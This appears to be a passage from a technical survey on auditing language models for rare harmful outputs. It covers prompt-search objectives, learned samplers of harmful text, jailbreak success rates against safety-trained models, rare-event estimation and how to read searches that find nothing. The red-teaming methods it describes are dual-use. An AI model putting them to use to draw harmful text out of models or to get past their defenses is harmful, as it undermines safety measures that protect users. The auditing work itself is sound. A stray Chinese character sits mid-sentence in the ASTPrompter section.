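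Xun and colleagues tested a simpler version with fixed prompts, so their results cover the search for outputs but not for prompts. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model, and used simple text rules to find behaviors such as profanity. They then compared each method's samples with these real examples. No method was accurate with little compute. Results from choosing a suitable instruction or adjusting the model's internal activations stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on real examples took about a million runs to match those methods, because it first required finding the examples by ordinary sampling.

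Their text rules have the same weaknesses as ARCA's word scores. One rule treats Chinese characters as a sign that the model has switched languages. The prompt with the highest rate, 10%, is a question about the name of a Tokyo landmark's mascot, and a correct answer could easily include Japanese characters that the rule counts as Chinese. Another rule checks for a single obscene word. In one real example, the model used that word while explaining an idiom, without insulting anyone. When the researchers adjusted the model's activations to make profanity more common, a published sample contained the word in a string of gibberish. The rule counted this as a success, and only the comparison with real examples showed that the model would almost never write such text.

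## How the three objectives are related

All three objectives depend on log p(o | x), but they differ in which outputs they count and how much weight they give each one. The classifier objective is a good basis for comparison because it covers everything the model might write. Its expected score becomes the expected harm of a prompt if we replace the toxicity score with a general harm score ψ(o), which can be any number that isn't negative:

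H(x) = Σₒ p(o | x) ψ(o).

A fixed-target search and a joint search each replace this sum with something simpler.

### The gradient of expected harm

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, connect expected harm to target sentences with a short identity. It uses log H(x), which is highest for the same prompt as H(x):

1. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value, so ∇log H(x) = Σₒ ψ(o) ∇p(o | x) / H(x).
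2. As in the REINFORCE gradient, we can replace ∇p(o | x) with p(o | x) ∇log p(o | x).
3. The result is ∇log H(x) = Σₒ w(o | x) ∇log p(o | x), where w(o | x) = p(o | x) ψ(o) / H(x).

The weights w(o | x) add up to 1 because H(x) is the sum of their numerators, so they form a probability distribution that favors outputs that are both likely and harmful. The gradient of log expected harm is the average gradient of log p(o | x) over outputs drawn from this distribution. This gradient is with respect to the prompt's embeddings, so a token-swap search could use it to rank replacements.

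Suppose a prompt leads to one insult with probability 0.01, to another with probability 0.001, and otherwise to harmless text. If each insult scores 0.9 and harmless text scores 0, the expected harm is 0.009 + 0.0009 = 0.0099. The first insult gets a weight of 0.009 / 0.0099, or 91%, and the second gets 9%.

Real classifiers rarely give a score of exactly 0. If harmless text scores 0.01, it contributes 0.989 × 0.01 = 0.00989, as much as the two insults together. Half the weight then goes to making harmless text more likely. If both insults were 100 times rarer, harmless text would get 99% of the weight.

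The identity also gives two ways to estimate the gradient. REINFORCE draws outputs from the model and multiplies each one's gradient by its score, so most samples contribute almost nothing when harm is rare. Drawing from w instead would make nearly every sample informative, provided harmless text scores close enough to zero, but it requires finding the harmful outputs first.

Xu and colleagues assume that the harm score depends only on the output. If the classifier also reads the prompt, the gradient becomes the average of ∇log p(o | x) + ∇log ψ(x, o). Because of the second term, the search by Wichers and colleagues could raise its score by making its prompts more toxic.

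### A target list as a frozen guess

The gradient of the fixed-target objective has the same form. For a list of k sentences, it is the average of ∇log p(t | x), with a weight of 1/k on each listed sentence and zero on all others. In effect, the auditor guesses the distribution w before the search and keeps it fixed while the prompt changes.

The guess can leave out harmful outputs or give the wrong weights to those it includes. A list of the two insults above would give each of them 50% instead of 91% and 9%. Because of these equal weights, averaging over a target list can favor a prompt that rarely produces any of the targets.

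An auditor can correct the weighting by maximizing the logarithm of the target sentences' total probability, log Σₜ p(t | x). The gradient then weights each sentence by its current share of that total, which is 91% and 9% in this example. This objective still leaves out every sentence that isn't on the list.

Fixing the weights on the target sentences can also help the search. The distribution w favors harmful outputs that the current prompt already makes likely, so a search that follows it tends to reinforce the harmful outputs it has already found. A fixed list still rewards the search for making each of its sentences more likely, even one with a probability of one in a billion, which would have almost no weight in w.

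The identity holds for one prompt at a time. If an auditor drew 30 outputs from w and used them as targets, the first step would roughly follow the gradient of expected harm. The targets would become outdated as the prompt changed, so the auditor would have to draw new ones.

### The joint objective as one term of the sum

With φ = log ψ and λ = 1, the joint objective φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x) becomes

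log ψ(o) + log p(o | x) = log [p(o | x) ψ(o)],

the logarithm of a single term in the sum H(x). For any prompt, the best output is the one with the largest term. None of the terms is negative, so the largest can't exceed the sum:

maxₒ log [p(o | x) ψ(o)] ≤ log H(x)

The joint objective is therefore a lower bound on log expected harm. If ARCA finds a pair with a value of −1.71, the prompt's expected harm is at least e^(−1.71), or about 0.18.

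If a single output accounts for all the harm, the bound is exact. If k outputs contribute equally, it is too low by log k, which is 2.3 for ten outputs and 6.9 for a thousand. The gap will usually be larger for long outputs, because there are more ways to phrase the same insult in a longer text.

Choosing φ = log ψ is natural for toxicity because Jones and colleagues already use a sum of log-probabilities as their score. The corresponding ψ is the product of the output tokens' toxicities and the prompt tokens' harmlessness.

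The connection depends on λ being 1. Suppose one pair has a ψ of 0.9 and a probability of 0.001, and another has a ψ of 0.09 and a probability of 0.02. The second contributes twice as much to expected harm (0.0018 against 0.0009), but with λ = 0.5 the first scores −3.56 and the second −4.36, so the search ranks the first higher.

The amount the bound leaves out also depends on how people use the model, since the sum has only one term under greedy decoding. Jones and colleagues give a related reason for looking for the maximum instead of sampling. Even the most probable output may have a low probability, but it appears much more often under greedy decoding or at a low temperature, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens.

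### Four prompts and four different winners

An invented example shows how far the objectives can diverge. Every output is one token long. The auditor's list contains two harmful outputs, but the model can produce others. The classifier assigns a score of 0.9 to harmful outputs, 0.01 to most harmless ones, and, by mistake, 0.95 to twenty harmless ones.

- Prompt A gives each of the two listed outputs a probability of 0.02.
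- Prompt B gives each of ten unlisted harmful outputs 0.03.
- Prompt C gives each of the twenty misclassified outputs 0.02.
- Prompt D gives one unlisted harmful output 0.2.

After B, C and D, each listed output has a probability of 0.0001. Thousands of benign outputs share the remaining probability.

The fixed-target objective averages the log-probabilities of the two listed outputs. For prompt A, the average is (log 0.02 + log 0.02) / 2 = −3.91. For the other three prompts, it is (log 0.0001 + log 0.0001) / 2 = −9.21.

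The expected scores are:

- A: 2 × 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.036 + 0.0096 = 0.0456
- B: 10 × 0.03 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.6998 × 0.01 = 0.27 + 0.00018 + 0.006998 = 0.2772
- C: 20 × 0.02 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.5998 × 0.01 = 0.38 + 0.00018 + 0.005998 = 0.3862
- D: 0.2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.7998 × 0.01 = 0.18 + 0.00018 + 0.007998 = 0.1882

The joint objective keeps only the largest product of probability and score:

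- A: log (0.02 × 0.9) = log 0.018 = −4.02
- B: log (0.03 × 0.9) = log 0.027 = −3.61
- C: log (0.02 × 0.95) = log 0.019 = −3.96
- D: log (0.2 × 0.9) = log 0.18 = −1.71

The true harm rate is the total probability of the outputs that are actually harmful. It is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 for A, 10 × 0.03 + 0.0002 = 0.3002 for B, 0.0002 for C and 0.2 + 0.0002 = 0.2002 for D.

| Prompt | Fixed-target objective | Expected score | Joint objective | True harm rate |
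|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.91 | 0.0456 | −4.02 | 4% |
| B | −9.21 | 0.2772 | −3.61 | 30.02% |
| C | −9.21 | 0.3862 | −3.96 | 0.02% |
| D | −9.21 | 0.1882 | −1.71 | 20.02% |

The fixed-target search picks A, the classifier search picks C and the joint search picks D, although B produces harmful text most often.

The classifier search gives the worst result, but it is the only search that a better classifier would fix. If the twenty misclassified outputs scored 0.01, C's expected score would fall to about 0.01 and the search would correctly pick B. The fixed-target search would still pick A, because it doesn't use the classifier. It could find B only if the auditor added B's outputs to the list.

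The joint search picks D with either classifier, which is reasonable because D has a high harm rate and gives the auditor one clear example to report. The joint search avoids C only because C's 0.4 probability of a misclassified output is spread across several outputs. If a single output had all of it, C's joint value would be log(0.4 × 0.95) = −0.97, and the joint search would pick C too.

The harm rates in the table are for sampled outputs. Under greedy decoding, A, B and D would all produce a harmful output every time, because the most likely output of each is harmful.

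### Counting more than one output

A search doesn't have to choose between keeping a single term and adding up all of them. Let q be any probability distribution over outputs that have a positive harm score and that the model can produce. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log H(x) ≥ the average over q of [log ψ(o) + log p(o | x) − log q(o)].

The right-hand side is the joint objective if q puts all its probability on one output, and the fixed-target objective plus a constant if q is uniform over a target list whose sentences have equal harm scores. The two sides are equal if q equals w.

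The formula for Transluce's propensity bound in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) has the same form. The reward for a prompt is λS(x, o) + log p(o | x) − log q(o | x), where S is the score for the behavior and q is the proposal model's distribution.

For prompt B, let q give each of the ten harmful outputs a probability of 0.1. The bound is then −3.61 + log 10 = −1.31, close to the exact log H of −1.28. Counting more outputs therefore corrects the ranking, placing B above D. But it also reintroduces the classifier's error, because for C, with q uniform over the twenty misclassified outputs, the bound is −3.96 + log 20 = −0.97, the highest value of all.

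The weight λ has a different role in the propensity bound, where it determines how rare harmful outputs can be and still dominate the average of ψ. A score of λS corresponds to ψ = e^(λS), so an output with S = 0 still has a ψ of 1. With λ = 10, an output with S = 1 has a ψ of about 22,000, so harmful outputs contribute more than harmless ones only if the model produces them more than about once in 22,000 samples. A higher λ lowers this threshold. Because the bound is on the average of e^(λS), an auditor can't read it directly as a harm rate.

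### Learned samplers of harmful outputs

The bound gets tighter as q gets closer to w, so several researchers have built samplers that approximate w. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) defines the same distribution for a pretrained base model. In the paper's notation, H(x) is the constant that makes the distribution's probabilities add up to 1.

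A model writes from left to right, but the harm score applies to the finished text. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a function to estimate the average harm of an unfinished text's possible completions. The sampler writes many texts in parallel, copies those with higher estimates and drops others. If one unfinished text has an expected harm of 0.1 and an equally likely alternative has 0.001, the sampler should keep about 100 copies of the first for each copy of the second.

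They also show how to test such a sampler. Its samples give a lower bound on log H(x), and with a single exact sample from w, one can also compute an upper bound. A small gap between the bounds means the sampler is close to w. However, this test doesn't check the harm score. After prompt C, 98% of w's probability is on misclassified outputs, so even a perfect sampler would return mostly harmless text.

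*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned sampler to make a model safer. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowers the probability of bad outputs mostly when it samples them, and it samples them less often as the model improves. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to keep finding low-reward outputs and trains the first to avoid them.

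The training objective affects how many kinds of harm the sampler finds. The usual objective in reinforcement learning minimizes the KL divergence from q to w, which allows q to leave out parts of w. After prompt B, a sampler that always returned the same one of the ten harmful outputs would have a divergence of 2.33, equal to the gap between the joint objective and log H. RePULSe minimizes the divergence in the other direction, from w to q. That divergence is infinite for the repetitive sampler, because w gives positive probability to outputs that the sampler never returns.

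The clearest test used DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, with the prompt "This man is a" and outputs of at most two tokens. The sampler learned from a toxicity classifier, but the final measure counted outputs containing any word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of producing a listed word. They added the probability that the first token was listed to the probability that only the second was, which took about 50,000 evaluations.

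Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept lowering it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. Its sampler evidently continued to find bad outputs that ordinary sampling missed, at least for one prompt and very short outputs. In the study's tests on two small instruction-tuned models, RePULSe generally achieved a better balance between raising average reward and avoiding bad outputs.

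In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues got worse results when they gave all outputs below a reward threshold the same harm score and all others zero. They suspect that the sampler learned nothing when none of its samples fell below the threshold. Zero scores for harmless text therefore make w more useful as a target but harder to learn. The researchers also expect a sampler to have trouble learning if the original model rarely produces bad outputs. An auditor would still have to search for prompts, because the sampler only finds harmful outputs for a given prompt.

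A sampler can also help estimate how harmful a prompt is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws outputs from q, a deliberately less safe version of a model, and averages ψ(o) p(o | x) / q(o | x), which corrects for the change in probabilities. If q were exactly w, this value would equal H(x) for every output, so one sample would be enough. The paper approximates w by shifting the model's internal activations toward harmful outputs, and this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The paper tests the method on safety-trained models, not base models.

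A sampler built for one definition of harm can fail when the definition changes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested this on toxic stories from the small base model TinyStories-33M. They set up each method for a strict toxicity threshold, then reused its samples with a looser one. For one prompt, the true rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 toxic stories per 100,000. The samplers of Zhao and colleagues and of Angell and colleagues had given good estimates for the strict threshold, but their estimates for the looser one were only 11.3 and 12.1 per 100,000.

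Liu and colleagues' own method samples all its text from the original model. At intervals, it groups unfinished texts that seem similar and continues about the same number from each group. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, so copying a promising text doesn't inflate the estimate. With the looser threshold, the versions they tested gave estimates of 28.5 to 33.0 per 100,000.

These figures are averages over repeated runs, and a single run can be far off. For another prompt, whose true rate was about 1.2 per 100,000, one of the best versions averaged 1.3 but had a reported spread of 2.0.

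### Replacing harm with variety

All of these methods need target sentences or a harm score. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* tests an objective that needs neither. It maximizes the entropy of the first output token,

−Σᵥ p(v | x) log p(v | x),

where the sum covers an allowed set of tokens v. Entropy is highest when all the tokens are equally likely, so the search looks for prompts after which the model could begin in many different ways. The auditor then draws many outputs and uses a judge to find any harmful ones.

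The study compared this with a fixed target, an opening phrase that agrees to the request. It used 100 harmful requests and four safety-trained models, two of which had extra defenses. These are the shares of requests that led to at least one harmful output:

| Model | Fixed target, 1 sample | Entropy, 1 sample | Fixed target, 50 samples | Entropy, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
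| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With one sample, the fixed target did better than the entropy objective on every model. With 50 samples, each objective was ahead on two models, but with only 100 requests, the small margins could be chance. An auditor who generates one output per prompt might therefore wrongly dismiss the entropy objective. But much of its success comes from the number of samples. On Llama 3.1 8B, drawing 50 outputs without optimizing the prompt succeeded for 46% of the requests.

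Entropy is probably less useful for base models than for safety-trained ones. A safety-trained model tends to begin its refusals in a few standard ways, so spreading out the first token's probability makes other replies more likely. A base model has no trained refusals, and the entropy objective doesn't favor harmful openings over harmless ones. In the four-prompt example, if every benign output has a probability of 0.0001, the entropies are 9.00 for A, 7.50 for B, 7.09 for C and 7.69 for D. The search would pick A because it spreads the most probability over thousands of benign outputs.

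## Checking a find and interpreting a search that finds nothing

If a search finds a prompt that leads GPT-2 to an insult, it proves that GPT-2 can write the insult. It doesn't tell the auditor how often users would see one. Let u(x) be the share of all queries that consist of prompt x, and h(x) the probability that the model's output after x is harmful. The share of queries that end in harmful text is then

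Σₓ u(x) h(x).

The objectives in the previous sections reward prompts for a high h(x). At most, they also include a term for natural wording as a rough substitute for u(x).

Suppose people send a model 2.5 billion queries a day, which Liu and colleagues cite as ChatGPT's reported volume. Prompt A is a string of word fragments that always leads to toxic text, but users type it only once in 10¹² queries. Prompt B is an ordinary question that leads to toxic text 0.1% of the time, and 5,000 people type it every day.

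| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Times users type it per day | 0.0025 | 5,000 |
| Chance of toxic output | 100% | 0.1% |
| Toxic outputs per day | 0.0025 | 5 |

Prompt A produces one toxic output every 400 days, while prompt B produces 2,000 in the same period. A search would still rank A above B, and under greedy decoding it would almost certainly count B as a failure, because B's most likely output is harmless.

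Prompt A can also matter because someone who wants toxic text can type it on purpose, and more people will do so once it is public. An auditor should therefore care about A if the concern is misuse, and more about B if the concern is accidents.

### Measuring how often a find works

The first check is to enter the prompt as ordinary text and confirm that the model still produces the output. The auditor can then estimate h(x) by drawing, say, 1,000 samples and counting every harmful one, whatever its wording. The probability of the exact output that the search found can be much lower than h(x), since the model may also respond with other insults.

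If none of the 1,000 samples is harmful, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate of harmful samples is below 0.3%. For n samples, the bound is about 3/n.

Estimating u(x) is harder because almost any fifteen-word sentence is very rare as an exact string, even if it sounds natural. The auditor therefore needs to know how many similar prompts have the same effect, and can test this by paraphrasing the prompt, replacing names and changing the punctuation. Users are much more likely to encounter the problem if most of the variants still lead to toxic text than if changing a single comma prevents it.

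### What GPT-2 writes without a search

Every search needs a comparison with text that the model produces without it. The standard comparison for GPT-2 comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They split about 100,000 English sentences from web pages in half and used each first half as a prompt. For each prompt, they drew 25 outputs of up to 20 tokens with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They then counted the prompts for which at least one output scored 0.5 or higher on Perspective.

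| Prompt | At least one toxic output in 25 | Implied rate per output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.6% |
| Non-toxic | 48% | at least 2.6% |
| Toxic | 88% | at least 8.1% |

The last column is calculated from the chance of avoiding toxic text 25 times in a row. Without a prompt, for example, that chance is 67%. Since 0.984²⁵ is about 0.67, each output has about a 1.6% chance of being toxic. The other two rates are minimums because some prompts lead to toxic text more often than others. If a few prompts cause most of the toxic outputs, the average rate must be higher for the same percentage of prompts to produce at least one.

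Even the smallest GPT-2 thus produces text that Perspective rates as toxic in about one of every 60 unprompted outputs. If a token-swap search makes 30,000 forward passes, the same number of passes could instead generate 1,500 outputs of 20 tokens each, about 24 of them toxic. The search is worth its compute only if it finds something that these outputs don't contain, such as a more harmless prompt, a rarer kind of harm or an accusation against a particular person.

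The 48% figure for non-toxic prompts overstates the risk from ordinary text. Toxic sentences are rare online, so Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity. About half of the sentences scored above 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did. More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are therefore the harmless beginnings of toxic sentences, and a model that continues web text well will often give them toxic endings.

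An auditor can still find a lot of harmful text without optimization. Each of the five models in the study, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, wrote at least one output scoring 0.9 or higher after each of 1,225 prompts. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

The classifier was also less reliable on generated text. When three of the researchers labeled 100 samples of each kind, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written documents and 80% of GPT-2's outputs. Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective and is shutting it down, so an auditor can't compare new results with the 2020 figures. The auditor has to rerun the baseline with the classifier used in the audit.

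### Rewarding likely prompts

One way to find prompts that matter in practice is to include their probability in the objective. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained one language model, the adversary, to continue a Reddit conversation so that a second model, the defender, would respond with toxic text. If s is the conversation so far, x the adversary's contribution of m tokens and o the defender's output, the reward is

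α c(o) + ζ c(x, o) + γ log p(x | s) / m.

Here c is the score from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, and p is the probability the defender assigns to the adversary's text, so the third term rewards prompts with low perplexity. The weights α, ζ and γ balance the terms.

For each conversation, the adversary wrote two contributions and the defender responded to both. Training with identity preference optimization then made the adversary more likely to write the contribution with the higher reward. Because toxic responses were rare at first, Hardy and colleagues sometimes replaced a pair with an example built from RealToxicityPrompts. They cut a prompt in two and trained the adversary to prefer the real second half to its own continuation of the first.

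The defenders had no safety tuning. These are averages over three turns of conversation, with log-perplexity measured by the defender:

| Defender | Source of prompts | Log-perplexity of prompts | Toxicity of outputs | Toxicity of prompt and output together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ASTPrompter | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | ASTPrompter without the perplexity term | 3.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
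| GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 adversary | 3.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | People trying to provoke a model | 4.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | ASTPrompter, trained against GPT-2 XL | 1.24 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 XL | ASTPrompter, trained against GPT-2 | 3.55 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 XL | Untrained GPT-2 XL adversary | 3.46 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

ASTPrompter raised the average toxicity of GPT-2's outputs almost tenfold, with prompts about as probable as GPT-2's own text. Removing the perplexity term more than doubled the toxicity again but made the prompts much less probable. For a 20-token prompt, a difference of 0.87 in log-perplexity makes the whole prompt about 40 million times less likely.

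Hardy and colleagues also report a twelvefold increase for GPT-2 XL, produced by an adversary trained against the smaller GPT-2. That adversary's prompts were slightly less probable than ordinary text. The adversary trained against GPT-2 XL itself achieved a fivefold increase with far more probable prompts.

The same trade-off appears with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model. An adversary trained against it raised average toxicity from 0.03 to 0.08 with prompts more probable than the model's own. The adversary trained against GPT-2 reached 0.45, but its prompts had a log-perplexity of 4.94, about the same as human-written prompts.

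A prompt with low perplexity can still be rare. At a log-perplexity of 3.1, a particular 20-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷. The untrained adversary is a better guide to frequency, because its prompts are ordinary samples. They led to outputs scoring above 0.5 in 2.7% of cases on GPT-2, 2.9% on GPT-2 XL and 2.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. ASTPrompter's 33% on GPT-2 is the rate after the adversary was trained to choose prompts.

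Many of those prompts were probably toxic too. The second term of the reward lets the adversary raise its reward by writing toxic text itself, and prompt and output together scored far higher than the outputs alone. When the researchers removed this term, the average toxicity of the outputs fell to 0.05, close to the untrained level. They think the adversary then got too few rewards to learn from. The results for harmless prompts are therefore much weaker than a reader would expect from the main figures. The researchers also used Detoxify for both the reward and the final scores, and they did only one training run.扩Testing with a held-out classifier and doing more runs would make the results more convincing.

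*BLOOM-WILT* shifts the model's token probabilities toward the behavior and, to keep the output plausible, excludes any token whose probability under the unmodified model is below a fixed floor. It was tested on 100 invented three-turn conversation scenarios per behavior. For self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B, its output tokens had a geometric mean probability of 40% under the unmodified model, compared with 27.5% for the original tool when it kept the best of several attempts. The least probable token had a probability of about 1%, compared with about 0.002% for the original tool.

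The increase from 51% to 100% on this behavior is in the average rating of how strongly the replies showed it, not in the share of harmful replies. With one ordinary attempt per scenario, the average rating was 23.5%. Even that figure comes from conversations that an auditor model designed to bring out the behavior. All four tested models were small chat models.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

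Other research estimates the probability of a bad output over a whole distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the chance that a random input makes a model choose one particular token under greedy decoding. They selected tokens with a chance between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

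Two of their methods use importance sampling, the same correction that Angell and colleagues use, but apply it to inputs instead of outputs. They draw inputs from a distribution q that favors the target token and weight each success by p(x) / q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs drawn from q produce the token, and each was a million times more likely under q than under p. The estimated probability that an input drawn from p produces the token is then 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁸.

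One of the methods constructs q by turning GCG's token swaps into a random walk through possible inputs. Wu and Hilton note that any search for bad inputs can supply such estimates if the ratio p(x) / q(x) is computable. ARCA doesn't meet this condition because it returns the best pair it found instead of drawing prompts from a known distribution, so its success rate can't be converted into a frequency.

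Quadratic logit decomposition, their alternative to importance sampling, removes the need to find inputs that produce the token. It records the model's final internal activations for ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

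Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) stress in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and then returns an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids zero estimates but tends to overestimate.

Their own method raises a threshold in stages. If one in ten activations passes each of eight successive thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. The method was less biased than the older quadratic logit decomposition on two of three models and about equal on the third. But the older method could perform better when the evaluation penalized underestimates much more heavily. An auditor choosing between the two therefore has to decide whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

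None of this yet gives a rate for insults after ordinary prompts. Wu and Hilton tested models with at most four layers, looked only at single-token outputs, and drew every input token independently, so the inputs weren't normal sentences. The methods of Angell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues handle longer outputs, but they estimate h(x) for one prompt and leave u(x) unknown.

### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

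In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of realistic queries to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger sample. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the query produces the target behavior. Drawing on extreme value theory, they assume that −log p for the highest values of p falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

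For instance, suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The corresponding values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the second is two thirds of the first. If the same ratio holds for each further factor of ten, −log p is 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 4.1 for the worst of 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the sample, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably.

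The main experiment covered two chat models and their base models. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. A simpler method, which assumed a log-normal distribution, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

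The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The highest probability for any single query is also only part of the risk. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful text, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

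These forecasts depend on future queries resembling the sample. They don't cover users who adapt their prompts to the model, and the study tested increases in volume only up to a factor of 1,000. For a base model, an auditor would need a sample of the text that people give it. Prompts from an optimization search shouldn't be in that sample, because the search selected them for their extreme results.

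### What an empty search proves

When plain sampling finds no harmful text, the auditor can still put an upper limit on how often the model produces it, but an optimization search that finds nothing gives no such limit. The behavior may not exist, or the search may have stopped too early, used the wrong targets or discarded abusive text that the classifier missed. Jones and colleagues, who developed ARCA, list certifying that a model doesn't have a failure as an unsolved problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when human testers find no risks, that doesn't imply the risks are low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources.

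Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Many inputs could produce a given output, but no feasible search would find one. The output's probability would still be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

The value of a null result depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this with two rates. Let q₁ be the probability that the search reports a success on a model with the problem, and q₀ the probability that it does so on a model without it. A failed search multiplies the odds that the problem exists by

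(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose the auditor initially gives a 50% chance that a harmful prompt exists and checks every find by hand, so that q₀ is zero. A failed search then leaves these probabilities:

| Chance of finding an existing prompt | Probability that one exists after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% |

The first row is close to the result in Carlini and colleagues' test, where ARCA missed nearly 90% of the cases known to have a solution. When a search with that miss rate finds nothing, the probability that a solution exists hardly changes.

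Classifier exploitation weakens the evidence further. If a search reports success on 90% of models with the problem and 85% of those without it, a failure lowers the odds that a model has the problem by only a third. If it reports success on only 10% of those without it, a failure divides the odds by nine. Kaur therefore argues that a high success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful a search is.

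Kaur applies the same formula to fixed sets of test prompts. If none of 520 prompts leads to harm, the result favors a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. So finding no harm in a test of this size is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

### Using targets that the search should find

An auditor can estimate q₁ by running the search on outputs that are known to be reachable. For example, the auditor can give the model natural prompts, save the toxic outputs it produces under greedy decoding, then search for prompts that lead to those outputs without using the original prompts. He and Glass applied the same principle with their control list of ordinary replies. A normalized success rate is a poor substitute because it leaves out every target that all the searches missed.

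If the model produces no suitable outputs, the auditor can plant one as a control by training a copy of the model to respond to an ordinary prompt with a particular insult, then run the search on the copy. Heavy training can make the planted insult unusually easy to find, so planting several with different amounts of training helps. The controls should also match the behavior under investigation in length, subject and type of prompt.

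If each run of the search has an independent 60% chance of finding a target, five runs will all miss it only 1% of the time. But if the search always finds 60% of targets and never finds the other 40%, five failures are no more informative than one. The auditor should therefore run the search on each control target as many times as in the real audit and count the targets that every run missed.

Even a high success rate on the controls is only weak evidence that a behavior is absent. That inference depends on real failures being about as easy to find as the control targets, which the auditor can't test for failures nobody has found.

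### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the search and to judge how much its success rate means. This invented example shows what a report on a joint search might include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and objective | GPT-2 Large; token toxicity plus λ log p(o \| x), with λ = 1 |
| Decoding rule | Greedy during the search; 1,000 samples at temperature 1 for each find |
| Search effort | 200 runs of up to 50 rounds, with prompts of five tokens |
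| Results | 31 runs succeeded and returned 19 different pairs |
| Prompt plausibility | Log-perplexity under a second model, compared with natural prompts of the same length; two readers judged 4 of the 19 prompts plausible |
| Independent labels | Two readers who didn't see the scores judged 14 of the 19 outputs harmful in context |
| Baseline | 10,000 outputs from natural prompts, with the same classifier and readers |
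| Control targets | At least one of 200 runs found a prompt for 60 of 100 reachable outputs |

In the example, the search succeeded in 15.5% of runs, and 74% of the different pairs were harmful. Neither figure is the rate at which GPT-2 writes harmful text. The auditor would get that rate from the samples and the baseline. The report should keep these percentages distinct, give the classifier's version and threshold, list the settings the auditor tried before the final search, and include the runs that found nothing.
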